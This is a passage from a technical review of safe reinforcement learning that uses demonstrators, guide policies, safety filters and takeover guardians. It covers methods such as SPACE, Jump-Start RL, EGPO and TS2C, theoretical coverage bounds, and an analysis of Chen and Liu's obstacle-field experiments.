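where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and w is a weight that falls during training. If w stays high, the learner cannot improve much on the demonstrator. If it falls too early, the learner loses its guidance before it can act safely. A schedule set in advance takes no account of how well the learner is doing.

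Yang, Simão and colleagues, a group led from Delft University of Technology, instead tie the weight to the learner's safety. They call the demonstrator the guide and the learner the student. Their method works like this:

1. In a simulator, train the guide to cover as much ground as possible at each step while keeping the expected total of safety costs below a limit. The guide receives no task reward, and it may have accidents at this stage.
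2. In the real task, let the student drive. After the first unsafe interaction of an episode, let the guide drive to the end.
3. At each step, add w · log(p_guide / p_student) to the reward, where the two values are the probabilities that guide and student assign to the executed action.
4. Raise w while the student's expected cost is above the limit, and lower it once the student is safe.

If the student chooses an action with probability 0.5 and the guide would choose it with probability 0.01, the logarithm is about −3.9. The student loses 7.8 points for the action when w = 2 and 0.39 when w = 0.1. This term is part of the reward, so the value estimate adds it up over future steps, and an action scores lower if it leads to states where the student will depart from the guide.

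The guide's input omits task-specific information, such as the goal's position, so one guide can serve many tasks. The guide may have chosen the actions in many of the records, so the program also weights each record by how likely the student was to choose the same action, and keeps the weights within set limits.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and repeated each experiment ten times. A fixed weight, a steadily falling weight and the adaptive weight gave equally safe students, but the student with the adaptive weight learned the task fastest. Training was safe when only the guide collected data, but the student never found a good policy. A student that collected all the data itself violated the constraint early on, though it eventually became safe.

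"Safe" here means that the average cost per episode stays below a limit, so a few unsafe interactions are allowed. The guide takes over only after an unsafe interaction has occurred, which would be too late for a car driving at a wall. A safety filter would act before the collision. The method also assumes that the simulator reproduces the costs of the real task, and the researchers do not count the interactions needed to train the guide.

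A safe controller built from a model needs no such training, but it usually outputs a single action a* rather than probabilities. An engineer could put a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around that action. The guide's log-probability for an action a would then be a constant minus ‖a − a*‖²/(2σ²), the same form as the squared-distance penalty that proved too hard for Chen and Liu's learner. The Delft version might still do better, because it applies in every state and its weight adapts.

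### When the demonstrator has different constraints

A demonstrator may have been trained or designed for different limits from the learner's. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, a project page for the work of Yang, Rosca and colleagues, gives the example of two driving instructors, a former racing driver and a former school bus driver. A learner that copies the racing driver is unsafe, and one that copies the bus driver is slow. Safe controllers can have either fault. A controller designed for a car that can brake at 5 m/s² brakes too late in a car that can manage only 4 m/s², and one designed for 3 m/s² brakes earlier than necessary.

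The proposed algorithm, SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), changes the policy in three steps at each iteration:

1. Raise the expected reward, without moving far from the current policy.
2. If the result differs from the demonstrator by more than an allowed distance h_D, replace it with the nearest policy that does not.
3. If the expected cost of that policy exceeds the learner's own limit h_C, replace it with the nearest policy that meets the limit.

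The order gives the learner's constraints priority over the demonstrator's example. The allowed distance h_D starts small. If the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous iteration, the algorithm increases h_D by v · (J_C − h_C)², where J_C is the current expected cost, h_C is the learner's cost limit and v is a constant. With a limit of 5, a current cost of 9 and v = 0.1, h_D grows by 1.6. This ensures that some policies are both close enough to the demonstrator and within the learner's limit. The algorithm uses local approximations to find the nearest policies, so a single update may still exceed the limit.

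Yang, Rosca and colleagues compared SPACE with other methods for constrained learning, including some with a fixed or fading imitation term, on five simulated tasks, from collecting apples to controlling traffic lights. They report that SPACE had, on average, 10 times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward. It was the only method to satisfy the constraints in every task. In the traffic-light task, it earned less reward than the other methods, which violated the constraint. The other methods all started with an imitation weight of 1, so the comparison does not show how well they would do with a weight tuned to each task.

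In one task, the demonstrator was a human player of a racing game who scored very little and did not solve the task, yet SPACE still improved on the player. The choice of demonstrator mainly affected how fast SPACE learned. A demonstrator that earned a high reward but broke the constraint helped most at the start, while a cautious one helped more later, when the learner could explore from well inside its limit. In a task where a robot had to move in a circle, letting the distance h_D grow led to 2.3 times the reward obtained by keeping it fixed. Yang, Rosca and colleagues do not guarantee that h_D will grow enough to include the best policy.

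### Letting the demonstrator drive first

Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning uses no imitation loss. The demonstrator, called the guide-policy, drives the first part of each episode and the learner drives the rest:

1. Let the guide drive for h steps, where h is at first close to the full length of the episode.
2. Let the learner drive for the remaining steps.
3. Train the learner on the recorded data with any suitable reinforcement-learning algorithm.
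4. When guide and learner together perform well enough, reduce h and repeat.

In an episode of 100 steps, the learner might first practise the last 10 steps, then the last 20, and so on up to all 100. At each stage it only has to learn a short stretch before it reaches states it can already handle.

*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the handover as replacing the original starting states with easier ones that the guide reaches. In a simulator, a program can do something similar by placing the system directly in a demonstrated state. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) gives the example of a backflip, where a learner that starts only from a standing pose must master the take-off before it can practise the rest. Nobody can place a real robot in mid-air this way, but the learner can start from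 any state that a guide can drive the robot to.

The guide only has to choose actions from observations and do better than a random policy, according to Uchendu and colleagues. Their mathematical analysis is more demanding. At each time step it requires

d_best(s) / d_guide(s) ≤ C

for every state s, where d is the probability that a policy is in that state and C is a constant. The guide therefore has to visit the states that the best policy visits, but it may take the wrong actions there. (The full condition compares only the features of a state that matter for the task.) A safe controller can fail this condition by being too cautious. If it drives a race track slowly, it never visits the fast states in which the best policy spends most of its time, so no finite C exists.

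With 20 demonstrations of lifting any object, the jump start raised QT-Opt's success rate from zero to 91%. The guide was trained on those demonstrations by behaviour cloning, which alone succeeded in only 19% of attempts. With 20,000 demonstrations, every method succeeded in 92% to 95% of attempts. Results in other tasks were similar but not uniform. In one maze, the jump start raised an existing method's score from 33 to 87 with 100,000 recorded steps, but made no clear difference with a million. In a task where a robot hand had to open a door, the jump start lowered the score from 50 to 29, even with the full dataset.

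Choosing h at random in each episode gave about the same final performance as reducing it gradually, though learning was slower at first. Uchendu and colleagues infer that the main benefit comes from visiting good states rather than from the order of the visits.

They also warn that a guide trained to stand still would hold the learner back until the handovers came early enough. The Safe Set Algorithm could serve as the guide only with a controller that proposes where to go. The method also does not protect the learner after the handover, so a safety filter would have to stay on. For example, if the guide hands over a car moving at 10 m/s, 12 metres from a wall, and the car needs 10 metres to stop, the learner has about a fifth of a second to start braking fully.

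### A guardian that can take over at any time

In Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the demonstrator watches the whole episode. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, liken it to a driving instructor who takes the controls in a dangerous situation. For each proposed action a in state s, the program does the following:

1. Look up the probability E(a|s) that the expert would choose this action.
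2. If it is at least η, execute the action. Otherwise, execute one drawn from the expert's own policy.
3. Store the transition and mark whether the expert took over.
4. Train one value network to predict future reward and another to predict future takeovers.
5. Shift the policy towards more reward and fewer takeovers. Increase the weight on takeovers while their number per episode exceeds a limit.

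The guardian is meant to prevent accidents, but its rule contains no direct measure of risk. It checks whether the expert would plausibly do the same, and so rejects a harmless action that the expert would not choose. The safety of training therefore depends on the expert. If the expert causes a failure with probability at most ε per step, Peng and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of failures is at most

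ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + K · γ/(1 − γ)),

where K measures the largest range of actions that the rule accepts in any state. The bound can be loose. With ε = 0.0001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, it allows 1.2 failures, although the expert alone would cause at most 0.01.

Peng and colleagues trained an EGPO learner on 100 simulated road scenes and tested it, without the guardian, on 50 new ones. The learner reached its destination in 85% of test episodes, compared with 86% for the expert and 57% for a clone of the expert. The clone had fewer collisions than the learner, but it drove at an average of 15 km/h, while the learner averaged 28 km/h.

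The expert was a policy trained with long reinforcement learning in the simulator, and the roughly 200,000 interactions of each EGPO run do not include that training. A smaller test avoids this problem by using a human guardian. On a single map, the learner reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 interactions, while a constrained learner without a guardian needed 185,000 for a similar result.

Peng and colleagues also tried a guardian that took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the success rate fell to 57%. This result does not show that disagreement is a better trigger than a true safe set, because no fixed-distance rule can reproduce such a set.

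A mediocre expert that takes over whenever it disagrees with the learner can hold the learner back. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner that tries to overtake a slow car when the expert would follow it. The expert takes over every time, so the learner never completes the manoeuvre and never learns that overtaking earns more reward.

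Their method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), compares expected returns instead. The teacher first drives alone, with some random noise in its actions, while a set of value networks learns to predict its returns. During training, the teacher takes over if

V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε,

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects if it acts itself, and Q(s, a) is the return it expects if the learner's action comes first and the teacher drives from then on. Here ε is a tolerance, not a failure probability. If overtaking leads to a state from which even the cautious teacher would earn more, the learner may overtake. The teacher also takes over if the value networks disagree strongly about the learner's action, since this suggests that they have little data on it. The program subtracts a penalty from the reward for the step before each takeover.

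With perfect value estimates, the combined policy earns at least J_teacher − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ), where β is the rate of takeovers, weighted by how far the two policies differ. With β = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it can fall at most 8 points short of the teacher, and the rule allows it to do better. The bound on safety costs is looser when the combined policy earns more than the teacher, so a gain in reward may come with more safety violations.

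In the driving simulator, the method reached similar performance with good, medium and poor teachers, while the medium and poor ones limited EGPO's performance. The method also had fewer accidents in training. EGPO was better in one of three other control tasks. The takeover rule needs a reward signal, and its protection depends on learned value networks. Unlike the monitor in a model-based filter, the rule does not check whether an action leaves a way to avoid a crash.

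### Unsafe actions that the system never executes

If a program stores only the actions that the system executes, the learner has to extrapolate the values of those that a filter or guardian rejects. Suppose a filter raises every braking proposal below 4.5 m/s² to 4.5, and the recorded returns are 10 for braking at 4.5, 9 at 5 and 7 at 6, since harder braking wastes more time. A value network that extends this trend in a straight line predicts a return of 17 for braking at 1, while the true return might be −100 for a crash.

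In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tries braking at 1, the car crashes, and the record of the crash corrects this error by lowering the prediction. With the filter on, the car brakes at 4.5 instead, and the program stores another return of 10 for braking at 4.5. The prediction for 1 stays at 17, so the learner keeps proposing weak braking.

The error also spreads to earlier states. The target for the preceding step uses the predicted value of the action that the policy would choose next, which is now 17 instead of 10. With γ = 0.99 and no reward in between, the target is 16.8 instead of 9.9. Training then favours actions that lead back to the dangerous state. Because the policy moves towards the actions with the highest predicted values, it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. The network could just as easily underestimate the value of weak braking, but that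 would do no harm here.

An imitation term counteracts this by pulling the policy towards 4.5 whatever the value network predicts. Once its weight reaches zero, the overrated action may become attractive again. EGPO changes the value network instead, using a technique called conservative Q-learning. In states where the expert took over, it minimises

b · (mean Q(s, a_learner) − mean Q(s, a_expert))

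in addition to the usual prediction error, where b is a positive constant. This lowers the predicted value of the learner's current choice and raises that of the expert's, without a false record of what weak braking leads to. When the learner chooses as the expert does, the two terms cancel.

Removing the conservative term lowered the success rate of Peng and colleagues' learner only from 85% to 80%, and the ranges across individual runs overlapped. The benefit may be small because EGPO's penalty on takeovers also discourages rejected actions. When Peng and colleagues removed that penalty but kept the conservative term, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road and never reached its destination in the tests.

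TS2C's takeover rule has the same difficulty, because it relies on value estimates for actions that the teacher may never have taken. The noise in the teacher's early driving provides some data on these actions, and differences between the value networks' estimates can show where data are missing. But networks trained on the same records can still produce the same wrong estimate, and each takeover leaves the learner's own action untested.

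Chen and Liu's two-buffer method has no imitation or conservative term, yet their learner reached the goal in most episodes. TD3 uses the lower of two value predictions, which may have limited the spread of overestimated values. The filter was also on during those episodes, so it usually corrected unsafe proposals before they caused a collision.

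## Why demonstrations can reduce the interaction needed

### What is being saved

Researchers often measure how efficiently a method learns by the smallest amount of data that yields a good enough policy. Chen and Liu write this as

J = min |D| such that R(Train(D)) ≥ R_min,

where |D| is the size of the data set D, R(Train(D)) is the reward of the policy trained on D, and R_min is the reward the engineers require. In practice, they train until the average reward over the last 20 episodes reaches 1,900 and count the data used up to then. Their reported averages imply that a successful crossing earns about 2,000 points, so the learner must succeed in at least 19 of those 20 episodes. If it has not managed this after 1,000 episodes, they record 1,000, which understates the true cost.

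The measured reduction in interaction depends on the performance threshold and on whether one counts episodes or steps. A learner that copies a mediocre demonstrator may pass a low threshold immediately but never reach a high one. A vehicle that waits at the bottom of the field uses more steps per episode than one that crosses quickly. In Chen and Liu's tests, learning from corrections reduced the number of episodes about tenfold and the number of steps 28-fold.

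Neither count includes safety violations during training, computing time or the work of building the safe controller. A method can reduce one of these by increasing another. For example, a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step uses more computing time to avoid crashes. Recording demonstrations in advance also takes interaction, which some researchers count and others leave out.

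### A corridor of ten steps

A learner has to get through a corridor of 10 steps. At each step, one of its four actions moves it forward, one leads to a harmless dead end, and two cause a crash. Any wrong action ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 point at the far end. A learner that picks actions at random succeeds about once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 episodes.

A safety filter that replaces every crash with a random choice between the two harmless actions raises the chance of choosing the right action at each step to one half. An episode has ten steps, so the learner succeeds about once in 2^10 = 1,024 episodes. A full demonstration shows the right action at every step, so a learner that copies it perfectly succeeds in its next episode. The table gives the average interaction needed to reach the first success.

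| Method | Episodes | Steps | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,048,576 | 1,398,100 | 699,050 |
| Random search behind the filter | 1,024 | 2,046 | 0 |
| Copying one demonstration (included in the count) | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The filter removes bad actions but contains no information about the way through, so the learner still has to search. How much the filter helps also depends on which actions it substitutes. If it always substituted the dead end, as a car's filter might always brake, it would prevent every crash, but the learner would again need about a million episodes. If it always substituted the forward action, the learner would succeed about once in 18 episodes, because the filter would show it most of the route.

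A partial demonstration shortens the search. If the learner can copy the first five of ten steps, it only has to find the last five, which takes about 4^5 = 1,024 episodes without the filter and 2^5 = 32 with it.

Random search is a weak baseline, however. A learner that remembers which actions failed at each step has at most three wrong actions to eliminate per step, so it gets through the corridor within 31 episodes, or within 11 with the filter. This works because the corridor has only ten states and each action always has the same result. In Chen and Liu's field, the obstacles start in random positions, so a learner rarely meets the same state twice and cannot rule out actions this way.

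### The argument and its objections

The case for demonstrations has four premises:

1. When rewards are rare, a learner that starts from nothing spends most of its interaction looking for a first success.
2. Demonstrations put successes into the training data at once.
3. A learner that stays in the safe set has fewer states and actions to search.
4. Copying a solution takes less data than discovering one.

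Before its first success, a learner has seen only rewards of zero or less, so its value estimate doesn't steer it towards the goal. This is less of a problem when the reward gives more guidance, for instance by rewarding every metre of progress. A learner can also find its first success without demonstrations. Chen and Liu tried a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and with the safety filter in place, a learner with this bonus needed about as few episodes as one that learned from corrections.

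The second premise fails if the demonstrator only avoids harm, as the Safe Set Algorithm does. A buffer full of its corrections may contain no examples of reaching the goal. When Chen and Liu used the algorithm without learning from its corrections, the vehicle neither collided nor reached the goal in 49% of episodes. The argument for such a demonstrator is that it prolongs the learner's own attempts, which helps the learner reach the goal itself. A controller that can drive the whole route, even slowly, demonstrates success directly.

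*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) gives theoretical support to the idea that a teacher can reduce the search. It considers a learner that does not know all its possible actions and has to discover them. With a teacher, the time to learn a near-optimal policy depends on the number of useful actions instead of the total number, provided the teacher keeps the chance of finding a useful action above some fixed positive value.

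But a safe set can be too small, and the learner may then quickly find the best policy in the set without coming close to the best policy overall. If the corridor filter wrongly rejected the forward action at one step, the learner would never get through, however long it trained. A filter designed for weaker brakes than the car has would be less limiting, but it would still keep the learner from approaching the wall as fast as it safely could. The loss is small if a good policy rarely visits the excluded states, as in the bound by Ainsworth and colleagues. Engineers can also enlarge the set when they have a better model.

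Copying needs little interaction in the corridor because one demonstration shows what to do in every state the learner will reach. In larger problems the copy makes errors, which can lead it into states the demonstrations don't cover. A copy also inherits the demonstrator's weaknesses, and *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) warns that the quality of the teacher's demonstrations heavily limits the learner. Further reinforcement learning can remove this limit, but it needs more interaction.

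A more basic objection is that the demonstrator's knowledge also took work to obtain. *Learning from Demonstration without Demonstrations* (2021) accounts for this work. Its method, P2D2, uses a planning algorithm to find demonstrations automatically, and its learning curves start only after the steps spent on that search. Comparisons that use an expert trained by reinforcement learning often leave out the expert's own training. For a safe controller, the work is mostly the engineers' work on the model. Chen and Liu take the equations of motion as given, but a real project would have to obtain them through measurements and tests.

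The engineering time spent building a safe controller is a different kind of cost from the learner's interaction with the machine. An hour of an engineer's time may cost less than a crash, and the same controller can serve many tasks because it depends on the machine and its constraints rather than on the goal. This justifies claiming that demonstrations reduce the learner's interaction. Whether they also reduce the total cost depends on how hard the controller was to build and how often the engineers can reuse it.

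### Replacing deliberate exploration with a teacher

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a teacher's demonstrations can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Earlier algorithms with guarantees, such as Kearns and Singh's E³, steer the system into states whose outcomes the learner cannot yet predict. On a helicopter, some of these states lead to a crash. The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter project happened when a human pilot explored by moving the sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in the air.

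Their algorithm assumes that the learner knows the reward and where episodes start, but not how the system moves:

1. Record a number of runs by the teacher and average their total rewards.
2. Fit a model of the motion to all the runs recorded so far.
3. Compute a policy that is nearly optimal in this model.
4. Run the policy several times on the real system.
5. If its average reward is at most α/2 below the teacher's, stop. Otherwise, add the new runs to the data and return to step 2.

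With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy earns at least the teacher's expected reward minus α. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, as well as continuous systems in which the next state is a linear function of the control and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. For finite systems, the required numbers of teacher runs, test runs and rounds grow at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, the length H of an episode, the largest reward R_max, 1/α and 1/δ.

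The proof relies on a bound for how far a model can misjudge a policy. Suppose the model's next-state probabilities are accurate to within ε for some set of state–action pairs, and the policy leaves that set with probability at most η. Then the predicted total reward is wrong by at most

H²·ε·R_max + η·H·R_max.

With H = 10, R_max = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the error is at most 0.2. After enough teacher runs, the model is accurate in the states that the teacher often visits, so it predicts the teacher's reward accurately. In the model, the policy from step 3 must do about as well as the teacher or better, since the computation could have chosen the teacher's policy. If the new policy does clearly worse than the teacher on the real system, the model's estimate of its reward must have been too high, and the policy must have visited state–action pairs where the model is wrong. The test runs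 provide data on these pairs. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no errors left that are large enough to cause it.

The guarantee describes how the required interaction grows, but the amount can still be enormous. For the corridor, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires more than 100 trillion teacher runs, although one is enough. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) points out that the guarantee needs on the order of 1/α³ teacher runs and 1/α⁵ interactions, so halving the permitted error multiplies them by 8 and 32 respectively. It also found that exploration still mattered in its experiments, where the learner had to imitate an expert.

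The theorem also does not rule out crashes. The algorithm improves its model through failed tests, and a failed test may destroy the helicopter. Abbeel and Ng report that none of the dozens of reward-seeking policies they had flown jerked the aircraft about as the pilot had, but this is practical experience, not part of the proof. A learner that must not crash would still need a safety filter during the tests.

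Abbeel and Ng note, however, that even bad demonstrations suffice if they pass through the right parts of the state space, because the first model only needs to be accurate for at least one good policy. A clumsy safe controller could therefore be a useful teacher, unless it is so cautious that it avoids those parts.

### How much coverage the demonstrations need

Later work puts a number on how well demonstrations cover a good policy. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, use

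C* = max d_best(s, a) / d_demo(s, a),

where d is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at a given time step, and the maximum runs over all time steps, states and actions. The jump-start condition compared only states, but this ratio also includes actions. In the corridor, perfect demonstrations give C* = 1. A demonstrator that is right 90% of the time at each step completes the corridor in about 35% of its runs, so C* is about 2.9. Random actions behind the filter give 1,024, and without it 1,048,576. If the demonstrator never gets past the fifth step, C* is infinite.

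This is called single-policy coverage because the data need to cover only one optimal policy. *A Tutorial* (2025) contrasts it with all-policy coverage, which requires a finite ratio for every policy. A safe controller cannot provide all-policy coverage, because some policies crash and its demonstrations never include a crash.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a related quantity, coverability, the best coverage of all available policies that any single data distribution could achieve. A low value makes efficient exploration possible even without demonstrations, under further conditions on the value estimate. In the corridor, the filter lowers coverability from 4 to 2 because it leaves two actions to cover at each step instead of four. This gain is much smaller than the drop from a million episodes to a thousand because coverability applies to a learner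 that explores well.

Xie and colleagues show that demonstrations alone can find a policy within ε of the best after about H³·S·C*/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states. They also prove that any method, even one that also explores, needs at least about H³·S·min(C*, A)/ε² episodes in the worst case, where A is the number of actions. Both expressions omit constant and logarithmic factors and include the demonstrator's episodes. In this worst case, it is best to learn from the demonstrator alone when C* is below A, and otherwise to ignore the demonstrator and explore. With four actions, even perfect demonstrations lower the bound only by a factor of four.

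Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, separate the two kinds of episode. With N₀ demonstrations and N₁ episodes of the learner's own, the final policy falls short of the best by an amount proportional to

1/√(N₀/C + N₁),

where C is a coverage coefficient similar to C* and never less than 1. A thousand demonstrations with C = 4 are therefore worth 250 extra episodes. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which no method can improve on this rate. In this formula, demonstrations never replace more episodes than their own number, so they pay off only if a demonstrated episode is cheaper or safer than one of the learner's. With a safe controller as the demonstrator, it usually is safer.

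The same work finds that the best data for the final policy may be poor data for the training period. A learner cannot tell from an optimal policy's demonstrations that other actions are worse, so it still has to try them unless it knows the demonstrator is optimal. In a small test problem, a learner given 1,000 perfect demonstrations lost slightly more reward during training than one given none, because it sought out actions missing from the data. On a real machine, some of those actions could cause crashes, so the learner still needs a filter during training, even with flawless demonstrations.

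These results compare demonstrations with very good exploration, which is often impractical in large problems because working out where to explore takes too much computation. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that demonstrations can remove this difficulty. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly fits a value estimate to both the demonstrations and the learner's own data, then has the learner take the actions with the highest estimated values, without any deliberate exploration. If the estimate is accurate both on the demonstrations and in the states the learner now reaches, the learner does at least as well as any policy that the demonstrations cover. If it is inaccurate in the states the learner reaches, the data collected there will correct it.

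Song and colleagues use a two-step problem to show why the learner's own data matter. From the starting state, the learner can go to state B, where both actions earn 1 point, or to state C, where only one action does. The demonstrations cover only B. Under both of the learner's possible value estimates, C can also earn 1 point, but the estimates differ on which action earns it. The learner may therefore choose C and then take the wrong action. Trying one action in C would show which estimate is correct, but further demonstrations in B would not.

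The guarantee requires that the demonstrations cover a good policy, that the value network can represent the results of its own updates exactly, and that the environment has a certain simplifying structure. The demonstrations must also make up a substantial share of the training data throughout, or the value estimate may become inaccurate in the states they cover. Chen and Liu's fixed ratio between buffers serves this purpose. The guarantee still does not apply to their method, because corrections alone do not cover a good policy and nobody has shown that TD3's networks meet the other conditions.

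Demonstrations made in a simulator raise a further problem, because the real system may respond differently. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, assume that the learner knows an upper limit ν on the difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. Their algorithm makes one optimistic value estimate with the simulated data and one without, and uses the lower. When ν is small, the guaranteed saving from the demonstrations of an action is proportional to

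(1 − H³·ν/Δ)²,

where Δ is the reward lost by taking that action instead of the best one, and the saving is zero once H³·ν reaches Δ. With H = 10 and Δ = 1, a limit of 0.0005 leaves a quarter of the saving, and 0.001 leaves none. These figures ignore constant factors. Wu and colleagues' lower bound leaves open whether another algorithm could still benefit up to a limit of about 0.01.

Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, reach a similar conclusion for a class of larger problems. Their algorithm also keeps estimates with and without the earlier data and uses the more reliable one, so misleading data leave it no worse off than learning online without them. When coverage is limited, the mismatch the algorithm can tolerate grows in proportion to the coverage. The algorithm also must be given a limit on the mismatch in advance.

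Corrections recorded on the real machine avoid this mismatch. Even if the safe controller used a faulty model to choose its action, the stored next state is the one the machine actually reached.

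## Measured savings in episodes and interactions

Theoretical bounds leave out constants, so they can't predict how many episodes a particular robot will need. Experiments can measure that number, but few isolate the effect of demonstrations, because researchers often change the filter, the starting states or the reward at the same time. Chen and Liu come closest to isolating it. They train the same algorithm on the same task with the same filter, and vary what the program does with the filter's corrections.

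### Crossing a field of 50 obstacles

The vehicle must cross the field from bottom to top. The reported averages are consistent with a loss of 500 points for a collision and a gain of 2,000 for a crossing. Chen and Liu repeat each training run ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

The experiments measure safety and learning speed separately. The safety test trains each learner for 50 episodes and counts how many end at the goal, in a collision or in neither. The speed test counts the episodes and steps each learner needs to reach the 1,900-point threshold, up to the limit of 1,000 episodes.

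Besides the correction penalty and learning from corrections, the experiments also cover three other aids: the adapted filter described earlier, policy noise and a novelty bonus. Policy noise randomly changes the policy network's weights at the start of each episode, so the vehicle behaves differently throughout that episode. The novelty bonus uses two networks, one of which learns to predict the other's output for each state. The program adds the prediction error, which is large in rarely visited states, to the reward.

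| Learner | Reached the goal | Neither | Collided | Episodes to threshold | Steps to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 2% | 66.3% | 31.7% | 1,000 (limit) | 1,000,000 |
| Filter only | 50.2% | 49% | 0.8% | 254 | 240,000 |
| Adapted filter | 68.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 245 | 230,000 |
| Filter and policy noise | 40.4% | 58.3% | 1.3% | 251 | 240,000 |
| Filter and correction penalty | 43.8% | 55.2% | 1.0% | 331 | 320,000 |
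| Filter and novelty bonus | 71.4% | 27.2% | 1.4% | 23 | 6,183 |
| Filter and learning from corrections | 89.8% | 9.4% | 0.8% | 26 | 8,464 |

The filter accounts for almost all of the gain in safety. It cut collisions from 31.7% of episodes to 0.8%, and learning from its corrections left that figure unchanged. Learning from corrections mainly helped the vehicle reach the goal, raising its success rate from 50.2% of episodes to 89.8%.

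With the novelty bonus, the learner reached the threshold in 27% fewer steps, although Chen and Liu had expected learning from corrections to speed up training the most. Learning from corrections produced the highest success rate. The bonus only worked with the filter. Without the filter, a learner with the same bonus reached the goal in 5.2% of episodes, collided in almost half and never passed the threshold.

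The choice of filter also made a large difference. Chen and Liu trained a learner behind a control barrier filter with a simple linear barrier function. Without learning from any corrections, it reached the goal in 74.6% of episodes, but the vehicle collided in 3.6%. This success rate was 24 points higher than with the Safe Set Algorithm alone, while learning from corrections added 40 points. When they built the barrier filter from the Safe Set Algorithm's own index, success fell to 52.8% and collisions to 1.8%. They did not test whether learning from a barrier filter's corrections would also help.

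### How to read these figures

The threshold applies to the average reward over 20 episodes, so even a perfect policy needs 20 to pass, and no learner could finish much sooner than these two did. The learner that used corrections took 26 episodes, which leaves about six for learning, and the one with the novelty bonus took 23, which leaves about three. Subtracting the same 20 episodes from the total for the learner behind the filter alone leaves 234, which is 39 times the figure for the learner that used corrections. With the 20 included, the difference is only tenfold. The gap of three episodes between the novelty bonus and the corrections is too small to rank them, especially since Chen and Liu do not report how much the ten runs varied.

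The average of 254 episodes may also combine successful runs with runs that got stuck. Ten runs with this average total 2,540 episodes. If two never passed the threshold, they account for 2,000 of those episodes, and the other eight took about 68 episodes and 50,000 steps each. Learning from corrections would then have saved about 60% of the episodes in a successful run, and its greater benefit would have been to stop runs from getting stuck. Chen and Liu report that the learner found a good policy in every run with corrections and could get stuck at the bottom of the field with the filter alone, but they do not report how many runs got stuck.

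The number of steps per episode supports this reading. The limits of 1,000 episodes and a million steps imply that an episode lasts at most about 1,000 steps. With the filter alone, the learner averaged 945 steps per episode, so most of its episodes must have run close to the time limit. With corrections, the average was 326 steps.

A single stuck run could also explain why the penalty appears to slow learning. If two of the ten runs with only the filter got stuck, one more stuck run would raise the average by about 93 episodes, which is more than the 77-episode increase seen with the penalty. The figures therefore do not show that the penalty did harm, but there is no sign in them that it helped.

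The novelty bonus seems to have produced a less stable policy than the corrections did. A learner passes when at least 19 of its last 20 episodes succeed, so the learner with the novelty bonus, which passed after 23 episodes on average, can have missed the goal at most about four times by then. But in the 50-episode runs, it missed 28.6% of the time, or about 14 times per run. If the two sets of runs were similar, it missed at least ten times in the 27 episodes after passing. The learner with corrections missed about five times in 50 episodes, and all of those misses could have come before it passed. The bonus may have kept drawing the vehicle into unfamiliar states after it had learned to cross. This difference in stability, which Chen and Liu do not discuss, makes the case for corrections stronger than it would be from the step counts alone.

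There were too few collisions to rank the filtered learners by collision rate. Over ten runs of 50 episodes, a rate of 0.8% is four collisions and 1.4% is seven. Faster learning still reduces total collisions, because the vehicle drives fewer episodes. At a rate of 0.8%, a training run of 254 episodes would have about two collisions, while runs of 26 episodes would have about one collision for every five runs.

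Chen and Liu measured success with the filter on. The 50 episodes are training episodes, and the filter corrects unsafe actions in both of their training set-ups. They attribute the remaining collisions to situations in which the filter could find no safe action. The video in the code repository *Safe and Sample efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Uncertain Environments*, by hychen-naza, marks the moments when the filter steps in, so it was running there too. The 89.8% therefore describes the learner and filter together. Chen and Liu report no test of the learner alone, so they do not show how much safe driving it had learned.

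All these results come from one simulated task, in which the filter knows exactly how the vehicle moves and where the obstacles are.

### Why learning from corrections was faster

Chen and Liu give two explanations. First, a separate demonstration buffer avoids the naive tuple's mismatch between proposed and executed actions. Second, a learner can copy a safe action more easily than it can work one out from scratch or from a penalty.

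The penalty experiment was meant to test the second explanation. It shows that this penalty did not help, but it does not show that the examples helped. A penalty record usually still contains the proposed action, so the learner with the penalty had the mismatch and also lacked examples. Either could explain why it did worse than the learner with corrections. Chen and Liu also tried only one penalty strength.

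The penalty may even have encouraged the vehicle to wait at the bottom, where it needs few corrections and so avoids most penalties. In mid-field, corrections are frequent and the task reward is zero, so a vehicle that tries to cross receives penalties long before it receives a reward.

The result with the novelty bonus is evidence against the first explanation, mismatched records. Chen and Liu describe the bonus as a change to the reward and the separate buffer as a different technique, so the learner with the bonus probably trained on mismatched records too, yet it passed the threshold in 23 episodes. The mismatch may slow learning, but it can't be the main reason the learner with only the filter needed 254. That learner's main problem was probably that it stopped trying to cross.

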